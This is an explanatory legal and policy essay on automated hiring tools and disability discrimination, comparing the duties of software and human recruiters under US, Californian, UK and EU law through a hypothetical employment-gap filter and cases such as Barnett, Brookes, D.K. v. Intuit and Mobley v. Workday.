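Software can also divide one decision among several companies. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a parser that is unbiased on its own but contributes to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking model and threshold. Each company may sincerely believe it has complied with the law. Even if they all cooperated, no single company could see enough to audit the whole system.

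The case for a higher standard is that somebody should be able to find and correct discrimination, but the employer can't inspect the model and the vendor can't see how employers use it. The law should therefore give both duties that employers don't need when their own recruiters decide. When the law puts every duty on the employer, as New York City's audit law does, vendors can cite trade secrets and refuse to take part.

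However, the applicant can still sue the employer, which remains liable for hiring that it delegates, whether to a software vendor or a recruitment agency. The employer lacks information about the vendor's tool, and Colorado's requirement that vendors document their tools addresses that more directly than a stricter liability test would. This argument doesn't apply to the retailer, which wrote its own six-month rule and could easily delete it.

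Zerilli and colleagues consider the related worry that the threat of dismissal or a fine can't deter software. They reply that software has no bad motives to restrain. But the people who sell and buy it do have motives, including saving money on tests.

### Is an applicant owed individual judgment?

Even an accurate and transparent tool may seem to wrong an applicant by treating her as one of a type. The computer scientist Reuben Binns develops this idea in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. Software works by generalising, either from rules or from training data, so if applicants are entitled to individual justice, a person has to make at least some of the decisions.

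But recruiters generalise too. The recruiter who follows a six-month rule of thumb gives the applicant no more individual justice than the retailer's filter does. It's also unclear that a private employer owes every applicant individual justice. An employer with 10,000 applications for 100 jobs will have to reject most people on fairly rough grounds, whatever method it uses.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), which is mainly about decisions by the state, law professor Aziz Huq rejects a general right to a human decision. He considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate, let people take part and hear reasons, treat them more as individuals, or prevent wider harm to society, and concludes that none of these justifies it in general. He prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". For most applicants, that might well be better than a few seconds of a tired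 recruiter's attention. But a tool that is accurate on average for people with 14-month employment gaps can still misjudge an individual applicant.

The narrower claim that applicants should be able to raise facts the designers didn't foresee still holds. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a system that decided whether ill people needed a carer. One question was about foot problems, and an assessor answered that a person had none, because the person was an amputee. In hiring, the missing fact might be that the applicant was having chemotherapy.

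The claim that applicants should have a chance to be heard applies to a simple, published rule as much as to an opaque model. It also applies to a recruiter who never reads cover letters. It is strongest for disabled applicants, because accommodation law already requires employers to respond to individual circumstances.

### How biased are recruiters and models?

The objection that software faces a double standard is more serious if human decisions are worse. Kline, Rose and Walters tested for racial discrimination by sending about 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest US employers, randomly giving the applicants distinctively Black or white names. Employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names, and 2.1 percentage points fewer of those with Black names. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of this gap.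 Companies with more centralised recruiting tended to discriminate less, which is some evidence in favour of formal procedures. But the results don't isolate human judgment, because some of these employers probably used screening software.

In *The Disability Employment Puzzle* (2018), Mason Ameri, Lisa Schur and colleagues applied for 6,016 advertised accounting jobs on behalf of well-qualified fictitious applicants. A third of the cover letters mentioned a spinal cord injury, a third mentioned Asperger's syndrome and the rest mentioned no disability. The researchers chose conditions that shouldn't affect an accountant's work, but employers showed interest in the disabled applicants 26% less often. The gap was concentrated among private companies with fewer than 15 employees, which the ADA doesn't cover, so the law may be reducing discrimination at the companies it does cover.

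In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) gave 29 language models profiles of candidates for 177 occupations. The profiles stated each candidate's qualifications, race, sex and disability status. Twenty of the models had been through alignment, the training that adapts a language model to human norms and preferences. The table compares their choices with the results of the field experiments.

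| Evidence | Black candidates, compared with white | Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | Women, compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kline, Rose and Walters | About 8% fewer contacts | Not tested | No clear average difference |
| Ameri and colleagues | Not tested | 26% fewer responses | Not tested |
| Human benchmarks in Wang and colleagues | 32% fewer responses | 41% fewer responses | 4% more responses |
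| Aligned models in Wang and colleagues | Chosen 9% more often | Chosen 6% less often | Chosen 13% more often |

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. The models' racial bias looks small next to the 32% figure, but it is about the same size as the result for large US employers, in the opposite direction. Even if a preference for Black or female candidates offsets human bias, an employer that bases decisions on race or sex risks liability for disparate treatment.

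For disability, the models did better than employers on either benchmark, but alignment made them worse. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after alignment and found that the disability penalty grew by 152%, from about 3% to about 8%. The advantage for Black candidates rose from about 2% to about 10%. Before alignment, the models hardly responded to qualifications, so their smaller biases may partly reflect near-random choices.

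Alignment also introduced an extra penalty for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates when a profile gave no work experience, with the largest penalty for disabled candidates. This should concern employers that use a language model to judge people who have been ill, although a 14-month gap is not the same as having no work history. The researchers suggest that the training data are part of the cause. In the one model family whose data they could examine, material supporting equality for disabled people was 40% less common than similar material about race.

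The paper calls its patterns robust across every model it tested, but that overstates the disability results, because some models favoured disabled candidates. Real résumés seldom state that someone is disabled, so the experiment may reveal little about how models treat proxies such as employment gaps. It also tested models alone, and a recruiter who sees a model's advice may decide differently from either the model or a recruiter working without it.

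Pymetrics' games didn't ask about race, and the company had tried to remove bias from each model. In real applications, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which meets the four-fifths rule. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of positions fell below four-fifths for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. An audit that combines all of a vendor's customers could therefore miss discrimination that a position-by-position audit would find.

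### Could strict rules make hiring worse?

If recruiters are more biased against disabled people than software is, rules that discourage employers from using software could hurt the people they are meant to protect. Zerilli and colleagues raised this worry about a House of Lords committee's 2018 statement that it might be necessary to delay some uses of neural networks until their decisions could be fully explained. They thought such a rule could keep new tools out of the fields that would benefit most from them.

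But employers that give up AI won't necessarily go back to reading résumés. One with 10,000 applications might add a knockout question, require a degree the job doesn't need, or close the advertisement after 500 applications. The retailer's gap rule already falls outside the EU's AI Act and New York City's audit law because a person wrote it. Rules that cover only machine learning could therefore encourage cruder filters. California and Colorado reduce this risk by covering any computation that plays a large enough part in the decision.

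The burden of a higher standard also depends on what it requires. Employers could easily tell applicants that a tool uses their employment dates, and few would abandon the software over that requirement. A duty to explain every calculation inside a neural network could rule the tool out, even if it were fairer than the recruiter who replaced it.

### Which decisions need a higher standard?

Every employer that automates a rejection should have to record what the software did and let others test it. This is a higher standard than recruiters face, but it is justified because software's decisions are easier to record and test than a recruiter's. The standard should apply to the retailer's simple rule as well as to a neural network.

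Other duties should depend on the tool. A vendor whose model screens people for hundreds of employers should test it for each type of job and check whether it keeps rejecting the same people across employers. A retailer that uses its own filter for one shop doesn't create that danger. If nobody can give the main reasons for a model's scores, an employer shouldn't use it to reject people without a further check, though it might still use the model to decide which applications to read first. Employers should have to give applicants a way to explain unusual facts before a filter rejects them.

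Zerilli and colleagues argue that standards should depend on what is at stake rather than who decides, since some people, such as supreme court judges, also make decisions that affect millions. On that principle, a recruitment agency that applied one secret checklist for hundreds of employers should face much the same duties as a software vendor. Zerilli and colleagues allow an exception if AI becomes far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because it would then make sense to hold it to the standard it can achieve.

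Legislators could also narrow the difference by holding human recruiters to a stricter standard. Ajunwa blames much of the bias in hiring on American law's deference to employers, which lets them reject people for vague reasons such as "cultural fit". The law could require employers to give every rejected interviewee a short, honest reason, which most could manage. Giving reasons to all 10,000 people who fill in a form would be harder, unless software wrote the reasons.

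## What must an employer do for a disabled applicant who is screened by software?

An employer owes a disabled applicant the same accommodation whether software or a recruiter screens her. If she can do the job but needs a change to the hiring process, the employer must make the change unless it would be too burdensome. The employer must also justify any criterion that screens her out because of her disability. She can bring a claim without statistics about other applicants, so a good bias audit is not a defence. The few accommodation rules that apply only to software mostly concern whether she can use the tool and how she can ask for an alternative.

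### Four duties under the ADA

The ADA protects applicants who can perform the essential functions of a job, with or without a reasonable accommodation. Cancer nearly always counts as a disability, and a 2008 amendment extended the Act to conditions in remission. The Act therefore protects the applicant with the 14-month gap even after she recovers, as long as she can do the job in the shop.

Under the US Code, an employer must accommodate an applicant's "known physical or mental limitations" unless it can show undue hardship. It also may not reject her to avoid accommodating her. An accommodation could be extra time, a test in another format or an exception to a rule, such as disregarding the 14 months. Because the limitation has to be "known", she usually has to tell the employer about it, which is difficult if a filter rejects her first.

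The Act also bans criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" a disabled person, unless the employer shows the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. The retailer's criterion is an unbroken work history. Unlike the wording of the accommodation duty, the wording of this ban does not mention what the employer knows.

If an applicant has impaired "sensory, manual, or speaking skills", the employer must also test her in a way that measures what the test is supposed to measure and not her impairment. For example, a timed quiz on shop safety shouldn't depend on how fast someone with arthritis can move a cursor. The employer can still test an impaired skill, such as typing, if the test is meant to measure that skill. The rule doesn't mention conditions such as autism or depression, so applicants who have them usually have to rely on the employer's other duties.

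Finally, before making an offer, the employer may not conduct a medical examination or ask whether an applicant is disabled or how severe the disability is, though it may ask whether she can perform particular tasks. A test can break this rule even if the employer doesn't think of it as medical. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a chain of rental shops gave a personality test to employees who wanted promotion. The chain said it was interested only in work-related traits, but a federal appeals court held that the test was a medical examination, partly because its designers meant it to reveal mental illness.

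An employer that screens applicants with software could break the rule where one that relies on a recruiter would not. A recruiter who notices that an applicant's hands shake has not asked her anything, but a game that times hundreds of her reactions might amount to an examination if it can reveal a neurological condition. A model that infers depression from a recorded interview is a harder case, because the employer asked only ordinary questions. Congress wrote the rule in 1990 with doctors and questionnaires in mind, so a court would have to decide whether analysing an applicant's voice is more like listening to her or examining her.

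### One applicant is enough

Unlike a disparate impact claim under Title VII, a claim under the ADA's ban on screening people out doesn't need evidence about a group. The ban covers "an individual", so the applicant with the 14-month gap only has to show what the filter did to her. In *Gonzales v. City of New Braunfels* (1999), a federal appeals court said that a disabled claimant can point to an adverse effect on himself rather than on a group.

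She still has to show that her disability was the reason for the rejection, because the EEOC's version of the ban, in Corada's *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions of the ADA*, adds the words "on the basis of disability". If the retailer's log lists the gap as the reason and her hospital records cover the same months, that should be enough. Her disability's role is harder to prove if the gap was only one of a model's many inputs.

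An employer therefore can't answer her claim with a bias audit. New York City's audits leave out disability, and even an audit that included it could fail to detect that a tool screens her out. Suppose that 9,000 applicants without disabilities and 1,000 with disabilities play an online game, and 60% of the non-disabled applicants pass. Ten of the disabled applicants are blind and can't play, so they all fail, while 594 of the other 990 pass. The pass rate for disabled applicants is then 59.4%, which is 99% of the rate for non-disabled applicants, so the audit would show almost no disparity even though every blind applicant failed.

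In May 2022 the EEOC warned employers in *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software, Algorithms* against relying on a vendor's promise that a tool is "bias-free". Vendors usually mean that they have compared average results by race or sex and adjusted the tool. That doesn't work well for disability, because an applicant's disability may lower her score even if other disabled people score well.

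Evidence that a test predicts performance is not a complete defence either. The EEOC imagined a business that requires a score of 90% on a memory game. The game may measure most people's memory accurately, but a blind applicant with an excellent memory can't play it. According to the EEOC, the employer must justify applying the requirement to this applicant and show that no reasonable accommodation would have solved the problem. Under Title VII, by contrast, the applicant has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

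Some criteria will pass this test. A delivery company can require its drivers to meet the legal eyesight standard, and no change to the hiring process will help an applicant who can't meet it. The retailer would find it much harder to show that 14 months of cancer treatment makes someone worse at serving customers, or that a day's extra training wouldn't make up for it.

### When is a neutral rule a defence?

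The Supreme Court held in *US Airways v. Barnett* (2002), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Disability Accommodation*, that treating everyone alike does not by itself excuse an employer from making an accommodation. An employer that refuses one therefore needs a reason beyond the fact that its filter treats all applicants alike.

Robert Barnett injured his back handling cargo for an airline and moved to a job in its mailroom. Two years later, at least two more senior colleagues planned to bid for that job. He asked the airline to make an exception to its seniority system and let him stay, but it refused after considering his request for five months. The airline told the Supreme Court that the ADA requires equal treatment, not preferences. Justice Stephen Breyer replied that an accommodation is a preference by definition. Otherwise, an employer with a neutral rule for assigning offices could refuse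 a ground-floor office to someone who can't climb stairs.

The Court nevertheless agreed with US Airways that a seniority system ordinarily prevails, because employees rely on it for job security and fair treatment. Barnett could win only by showing special circumstances, for example that the airline already made so many exceptions that one more would hardly matter.

The retailer's six-month rule has a weaker claim to this protection, since applicants don't plan their careers on the expectation that the retailer will reject other people for gaps. An employer might argue that applicants also expect uniform treatment. That argument is stronger for a competitive exam, where a higher mark for one person can deprive another of a place, than for a filter that selects which applications a recruiter will read. If a court did accept it, software might have a small advantage over a human recruiter,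 because a filter that never makes exceptions looks more like a settled system than a rule of thumb that a recruiter waives whenever he is short of candidates.

*Barnett* also requires the applicant to show that the accommodation seems reasonable in the ordinary run of cases. The employer must then show that it would cause undue hardship in its particular circumstances. Suppose 100 of the retailer's 10,000 applicants ask it to overlook a gap caused by illness. If a recruiter spends five minutes on each request, the work takes a little over eight hours, which a large retailer would struggle to show is an undue hardship.

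A neutral rule protects an employer against a claim of disparate treatment. Joel Hernandez, the plaintiff in *Raytheon Co. v. Hernandez* (2003), had resigned from the company to avoid dismissal after testing positive for cocaine. More than two years later he reapplied, enclosing letters from his pastor and an Alcoholics Anonymous counsellor. The employee who rejected him said that the company did not rehire people it had dismissed for misconduct, and that she didn't know about his addiction. The Supreme Court held that such a policy is a legitimate reason for rejecting an applicant, so the only remaining question was whether it was the real reason Hernandez was rejected.

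The retailer could use the same defence if the applicant accused it of rejecting her because she had had cancer. It would probably have better evidence than Raytheon did, because it could use its logs to show that it applied the six-month rule to everyone. Raytheon had told the EEOC that it rejected Hernandez for "his demonstrated drug use" and a lack of evidence that he had recovered, which didn't quite match its claim that it had followed a neutral policy. When the case went back to the appeals court, the court let Hernandez take his claim to trial.

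The defence doesn't work against a claim that the rule screened out a disabled applicant or that the employer failed to accommodate her. Hernandez was too late in raising the policy's effect on recovering addicts, so the Supreme Court did not decide whether that effect was lawful, but it did confirm that the ADA allows such claims.

An employer could still argue that the applicant needs group statistics, because the Court described the ban on screening people out as a form of disparate impact. That argument is weak, because the Act refers to "an individual" and the Court did not have to interpret that phrase to decide Hernandez's case.

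### The EEOC's advice and its removal

One example in the EEOC's 2022 guide closely resembles the retailer's filter. A chatbot rejects everyone who mentions a significant gap in employment. The EEOC thought this could screen out an applicant because of her disability if she had stopped work for medical treatment. The EEOC also warned that software that judges problem-solving by analysing speech is unlikely to be fair to an applicant with a speech impediment. The table gives other examples from the guide.

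| Tool | Applicant | Problem | Possible accommodation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed knowledge test | Has limited use of her hands | Keyboard or trackpad slows her down | Spoken answers |
| Personality test based on successful staff | Has post-traumatic stress disorder | Low score for ignoring distractions | Quiet workstation or noise-cancelling headphones in the job |
| Chatbot that rejects would-be cashiers who can't stand for long | Uses a wheelchair | Tool assumes that cashiers must stand | Lower cash register |

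A model trained on current employees learns how people perform in ordinary working conditions, but a disabled employee may be entitled to different ones. The model could correctly predict that she would struggle in a noisy office and still be wrong about how well she would do the job in a quiet one. The Justice Department adds, in *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*, that an employer's current staff may include few disabled people because employers have historically excluded them from many jobs.

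The EEOC also said that an applicant can request an accommodation without mentioning the ADA or using the word "accommodation". She only has to tell the employer that a medical condition may make a test difficult or lower her score. The employer must respond promptly, though it can ask for medical evidence if her disability isn't obvious. If she tells the vendor instead and the vendor does nothing, the employer is probably still liable, even if it never heard about the problem. She can also ask for a different assessment after getting a bad result.

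The EEOC encouraged employers to tell applicants in advance what a tool measures and how, and which disabilities might lower the result. It called this a "promising practice" because the ADA does not require employers to describe their tools.

On 27 January 2025, a week after President Trump took office, the EEOC removed AI guidance from its website, according to K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025). Seyfarth lists the 2022 disability guide among the documents removed. The agency said it was reviewing them for consistency with Trump's executive order on AI, according to TechTarget's *Trump actions could undermine EEOC AI bias efforts*. The link to the guide still did not work in March 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026). The Justice Department's companion guide was still online in July 2026, and the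 EEOC's general guidance on reasonable accommodation was still online in August.

Removing the guide did not change anyone's legal duties, because it never had the force of law. The ADA and the EEOC's regulation on screening people out still bind employers, and the agency can't repeal that regulation by taking down guidance. The EEOC's plan to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines doesn't affect these claims either, because the Guidelines never applied to disability. The main loss is a clear explanation of the law, which an applicant without a lawyer probably needed more than a large employer did.

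The EEOC might not pursue a complaint about a screening rule. The National Law Review's *Final Impact?* (2025) explains that the agency's instruction of September 2025 covered every charge based solely on disparate impact. An official who followed the description in *Raytheon* might close such a complaint under that instruction. A refusal to accommodate is a safer basis for a complaint. Law360's *4 Takeaways As EEOC Wraps Up 2026 Fiscal Year* reports that the agency's recent lawsuits reflect a focus on accommodation under the ADA. An applicant who asked the retailer to overlook her gap and got no reply should therefore complain about both the screening rule and the failure to accommodate her.

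### California's rules on automated assessments

California's civil-rights regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. They are separate from the state's privacy rules on ADMT and apply to any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so they cover the retailer's gap rule.

Under the California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025), a tool that measures an applicant's dexterity or reaction time may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, and the employer may need to offer an accommodation. Tests, questions or puzzle games that elicit information about a disability may also be unlawful medical inquiries, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against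 Employment Discrimination* (2025). Employers must keep data from these systems for at least four years, which gives a rejected applicant more time to find out what happened.

Most of this spells out how existing law applies to software, and a paper test of reaction time could break the same law. But one provision is specific to technology. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, if an online application system screens or ranks people by when they can work, the employer must show that this is job-related and necessary, and must give applicants a way to request an accommodation. Someone who has dialysis on Tuesdays and Thursdays could then explain her schedule before the system rejects her. The provision would help applicants more if it covered every kind of automatic rejection, including for employment gaps.

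California's underlying statute is also broader than the ADA, whether a person or software makes the decision. It covers employers with five or more employees, and a condition doesn't have to limit someone "substantially" to count as a disability. Failing to discuss possible accommodations in good faith is itself a violation.

### A multiple-choice test in Britain

The UK Employment Appeal Tribunal considered a computer-marked test in *The Government Legal Service v Ms T Brookes* (2017). Terri Brookes, a law graduate with Asperger's syndrome, applied to train as a government lawyer. Several thousand people applied each year for about 35 places. The first stage was an online multiple-choice test of how they would handle situations at work. Before the competition opened, she asked to write short answers instead. The Service told her that no other format was available. It could give applicants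 extra time, but the first test had no time limit. She scored 12 out of 22, and the pass mark was 14.

The Service argued that a computer could mark multiple-choice answers objectively, whereas written answers would need human judgment, cost more and be difficult to compare. It also argued that the format was inseparable from the skill it tested, the ability to make effective decisions.

The employment tribunal that first heard the case accepted that the Service needed to test this skill, but thought it could test the few people who asked in another way. It found that the Service had refused "on principle rather than on practical grounds". The appeal tribunal upheld the decision. Brookes won £860, along with a recommendation that the Service apologise and review its procedures.

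Her evidence was mostly about herself. Her university had adjusted her exams, she was clearly capable, and nobody offered another explanation for her score. Both sides' psychiatrists also agreed that people with Asperger's would ordinarily find such a test harder, though some do well. Only one of the few applicants who had declared a similar condition passed. The Service's lawyer objected that the sample was very small and that no one else had asked for a different format. The tribunal replied that the same disability can affect people differently. The appeal tribunal added that she only had to show that the format made passing substantially more difficult, not that Asperger's made her fail.

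She won under three provisions of the Equality Act. The first, indirect discrimination, requires a disadvantage to a group as well as to the claimant. The second, the duty to make reasonable adjustments, requires only that the employer's practice put the claimant at a substantial disadvantage compared with people who aren't disabled. The third, which requires no comparison with anyone else, bans treating a person unfavourably "because of something arising in consequence of" their disability, unless the employer can justify it.

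The third provision suits the applicant with the 14-month gap well because her cancer caused the gap. US law has no exact equivalent. Hernandez could have used a similar provision to challenge his rejection for misconduct that he attributed to addiction, but British regulations generally exclude addiction to illegal drugs from the definition of disability. In the UK, as in the US, the applicant's claim may depend on whether the retailer knew, or should have known, about her illness.

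Brookes might have found the ADA's rule on tests less useful, because Asperger's doesn't obviously impair sensory, manual or speaking skills, but she could have relied on the ADA's duty to accommodate and its ban on screening out disabled people. British law also restricts health questions before a job offer, but an employer may ask whether an applicant needs an adjustment to an assessment.

### The EU duty and accessible software

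The EU's Employment Equality Directive (2000/78) requires employers to take "appropriate measures, where needed in a particular case" to give a disabled person access to employment. Employers are exempt if the measures would impose a "disproportionate burden", which depends on the cost, the employer's size and resources, and any public funding.

*Tartu Vangla* (2021), a case about an Estonian prison officer, suggests how the EU's Court of Justice might view a strict automated cut-off. The prison dismissed him after more than 14 years in the job because his hearing in one ear fell below a legal minimum. The regulation didn't let him use a hearing aid to meet that minimum, although officers could wear glasses to meet the eyesight standard. The Court held that the directive does not allow such an absolute bar if nobody can check whether the individual can do the job, with an accommodation if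 necessary. The case didn't involve an algorithm, but a filter that rejects everyone below a certain score leaves just as little room for that check.

*HK Danmark* (2013) concerned a rule closer to the retailer's gap rule. Danish law let employers dismiss staff on shorter notice if those staff had taken 120 days of paid sick leave within a year. The Court held that this apparently neutral rule could put disabled workers at a disadvantage because they are more likely to be ill, so it needed justification. It also held that an illness, curable or not, can be a disability if it causes a long-term limitation that hinders someone at work. Fourteen months of cancer treatment could well qualify. But unlike American and British law, the directive does not expressly protect people who have recovered, so the applicant might have a harder case in Paris than in London.

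The EU's AI Act requires vendors to make high-risk systems, including hiring tools, meet the accessibility requirements in two directives. One directive covers public-sector websites and apps, and the other covers products and services such as computers and online shopping. Neither lists recruitment software, so a vendor could argue that the requirements don't cover a private employer's hiring game. The Act's preamble supports a broader reading, since it calls for full and equal access for people with disabilities. Like the other duties on high-risk hiring systems, this one starts in December 2027.

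Accessibility should let a blind applicant play the memory game with a screen reader, but a model could still give her a lower score for playing slowly. She would need the employer to accommodate her by changing how it assesses her.

### Is the duty higher for software?

None of these laws requires an employer to make a larger or more expensive accommodation because it used software. The differences are mostly in how an applicant can request an accommodation and what a vendor must build.

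| Law | When the employer must make a change | Limit on the duty | Extra accommodation rule for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | A qualified applicant has a known limitation | Undue hardship | None |
| California civil-rights law | Similar to the ADA, with a broader definition of disability | Undue hardship | A way to request an accommodation if an online system screens by schedule |
| UK Equality Act | A practice puts a disabled applicant at a substantial disadvantage | What is reasonable | None |
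| EU Directive 2000/78 | A disabled person needs a change in a particular case | Disproportionate burden | None, but the AI Act requires accessible tools from vendors |

The same duty can still mean more work for an employer that automates its screening. A recruiter interviewing an applicant with a stammer can give her more time. If software scores her speech instead, the employer has to offer her another assessment, find someone to carry it out and compare her result fairly with thousands of automated scores before it fills the job.

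## Does the accommodation duty still work when no person sees the application?

The duty to accommodate often fails when software rejects an applicant before anyone reads her application, because an employer generally has to accommodate only a disability that it knows about or should know about. The ADA's ban on screening out disabled people still protects her, as do the European bans on indirect discrimination, but usually only after she has been rejected. Employers can prevent much of this harm by dropping criteria they can't justify and by offering every applicant an alternative to automated screening before the software runs.

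### What does the employer have to know?

The ADA's accommodation duty covers only "known" limitations. Title VII doesn't mention knowledge, a difference Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out in *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015). In that case, a clothing chain had rejected Samantha Elauf because her headscarf broke its dress code. She hadn't asked for an exception, but the assistant manager who interviewed her guessed that she wore the scarf for religious reasons. The Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable under Title VII for rejecting someone to avoid accommodating her religion, even if it only suspects that she needs an accommodation.

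In *Brady v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2008), which concerned a pharmacy worker with cerebral palsy, a federal appeals court held that an employer must respond to an obvious disability even if the employee doesn't ask for accommodation. No disability is obvious to an employer whose staff see only a list of scores. A recruiter who meets an applicant may see her wheelchair or hear her stammer and offer help, though he may also notice and do nothing.

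British law is a little more generous to applicants. An employer has a duty to make adjustments unless it didn't know, and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know, that the applicant was disabled and likely to be disadvantaged by its process. An employer that never asks applicants whether they need an adjustment may struggle to show that it couldn't reasonably have known.

The British ban on treating someone unfavourably because of something arising from a disability, such as an employment gap, also depends on the employer's knowledge. But in *City of York Council v Grosset* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that the employer only has to know about the disability, not that it caused the problem. A retailer that knew about an applicant's cancer couldn't excuse itself by saying that it never connected the cancer with the gap. The EU directive doesn't mention knowledge, but it requires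 measures "in a particular case", and an employer can hardly take them if it doesn't know about the case.

It's less clear what an employer knows if nobody opens the applicant's cover letter. Suppose she writes that she spent 14 months having chemotherapy, and the retailer's filter rejects her while the letter is unread on its server. A British tribunal might well decide that a company that invites cover letters should know what they contain. An American retailer could argue that it knows only what its staff have read. The EEOC's position on unanswered requests to vendors weighs against that argument, because it doesn't depend on whether the employer's staff heard about the request.

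### From notice to adjustment

Accommodation normally starts when an applicant learns what a hiring process involves and sees that her disability will cause a problem. She tells the employer, they discuss it, and the employer changes something. Software can keep this from starting, because the applicant may not know what it measures. The EEOC describes a program that rates employees partly on their keystrokes per minute. A blind employee who dictates her work would get a poor rating without knowing why. If her employer told her about the keystrokes, she would know to ask for another measure.

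Software can also reject applicants before they have time to negotiate an adjustment. Derek Mobley says his rejections often came within minutes, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*.

An applicant who knows about the problem and asks for help may still not get it. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and the interview vendor HireVue on behalf of D.K., an Intuit employee. D.K. is a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she had worked for Intuit over five tax seasons and earned a bonus every year. In 2023 she warned the head of Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue's video interviews might exclude disabled applicants. The next year she applied for a promotion, and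 Intuit sent her a HireVue interview.

The invitation didn't mention accommodations and gave a contact address only for technical support. D.K. knew from experience how to make a request, so she asked for a human captioner. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in the software, but she found no such option when she started the interview. She relied on her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. Intuit rejected her in August 2024, and she later received feedback advising her to "practice active listening".

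The complaint also alleges that HireVue's software transcribes applicants' answers and scores the transcripts. It cites a study in which several speech-recognition systems got, on average, half the words wrong when deaf and hard-of-hearing people spoke. D.K. had already had this problem with software Intuit used to check whether employees followed a script on calls, which marked her down because it got her words wrong. She says Intuit responded by taking her off the phones.

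Intuit and HireVue both say the complaint is entirely without merit. HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment", and Intuit said it accommodates all candidates. Public Justice, one of the groups representing D.K., lists no outcome on its page *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*.

If HireVue is right, her claim that software misheard her interview answers largely fails. Her captioning claim would remain, because she needed to understand the questions whether a person or a program judged her answers. Intuit couldn't claim ignorance of her deafness, which it had known about for years. On her account, the company had all the information it needed, but its response didn't solve the problem.

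### Should the applicant disclose her disability?

D.K. considered asking Intuit to waive the HireVue interview but didn't, because she feared the request would hurt her chances. Applicants from outside the company have more reason to worry, because they can't point to years of good work there.

The applicant with the 14-month gap takes a risk whether or not she discloses her illness. Suppose recruiters would interview 20% of people like her if they didn't know about the illness. In the experiment by Ameri and colleagues, employers showed interest in disabled applicants 26% less often. If the same penalty applied to her, disclosing would cut her chance of an interview to 14.8%. But if the employer has a filter that rejects everyone with a long gap, her chance is zero if she says nothing.

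Let *p* be the probability that an employer uses such a filter. If she says nothing, her chance of an interview is 20% × (1 − *p*). If she discloses and the employer always exempts her from the filter, her chance is 14.8% whatever *p* is. The two chances are equal when *p* is 26%, so she should disclose only if she thinks more than about a quarter of employers use the filter. If disclosing gets her past the filter only half the time, that threshold rises to about 41%.

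Ameri and colleagues didn't test cancer, and the penalty for it could be quite different. Still, the calculation gives a sense of how much it would help her if the employer gave notice of whether its software uses employment dates.

The timing of disclosure is also worse with software. An applicant who meets an interviewer can form an impression of that person before deciding what to say about a disability. If a software filter comes first, she has to disclose it in a web form without knowing who will read it.

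### The 14-month gap, by filter and by recruiter

Suppose she applies to the retailer at 9 p.m. without mentioning her cancer, and the filter rejects her at 9:01. The retailer didn't know about the cancer and had no realistic chance to find out, so it probably had no duty to accommodate her. But it still screened her out because of a disability, which is unlawful under the ADA unless it can justify the rule.

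If she writes back the next morning and explains the gap, the retailer knows the reason for it. She could ask for a different assessment and, as the EEOC advises, for a chance to explain how she could do the job well despite the result. The duty to accommodate can then arise, but it helps her much less if the retailer has filled the job or sent the rejection from an address that doesn't accept replies. She may also not know what to explain, because a standard rejection email wouldn't mention the gap. She has only 180 days to file a charge with the EEOC, or 300 where a state or local law also covers the employer.

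At the second firm, a recruiter reads her résumé and sees the gap. If she hasn't explained it, he knows no more about her disability than the retailer did. He might wonder whether she was ill, but American law doesn't allow him to ask. His rule of thumb screens her out just as the filter does.

In Britain, he should consider disregarding the gap if he reads a letter that mentions chemotherapy. In the United States, his duty is clearest if she has asked him to disregard it. After reading the letter, he might make the exception, or he might reject her because he expects her to get ill again, which would be disparate treatment. The retailer's filter couldn't do either, because it uses only the dates.

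| Duty | Filter, illness not mentioned | Filter, unread letter mentions illness | Recruiter, illness not mentioned | Recruiter reads letter about illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodate her | Not before the rejection | Arguable, especially in the UK | Probably not | Yes in the UK; in the US, clearest if she asks |
| Don't screen her out without justification (ADA) | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
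| Don't reject her because she had cancer | No breach | No breach | No breach | Possible breach |

A recruiter gives an applicant a better chance of an accommodation than an automated filter does only if she discloses her illness and he reads the disclosure. He also creates a risk of prejudice that the filter doesn't. If she would rather keep her illness private, she gains little from having a person apply the same rule, beyond the chance that he might forget to apply it.

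### Employment gaps in *Mobley v. Workday*

A similar question about gaps has come up in *Mobley v. Workday*. One of the plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, has cancer and asthma. In March 2026 Judge Lin dismissed her disability claim because, as Bussing explains, the complaint did not allege that Workday's tools could detect either condition. The judge gave her until 27 March to fix the complaint, HR Dive reported.

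The new complaint alleges that hiring algorithms can infer that an applicant has been ill, without any record of a diagnosis, and screen her out for it. Maatman and colleagues quote its examples of the data used, which include "medical-related leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery". Sellers also lists gaps in employment.

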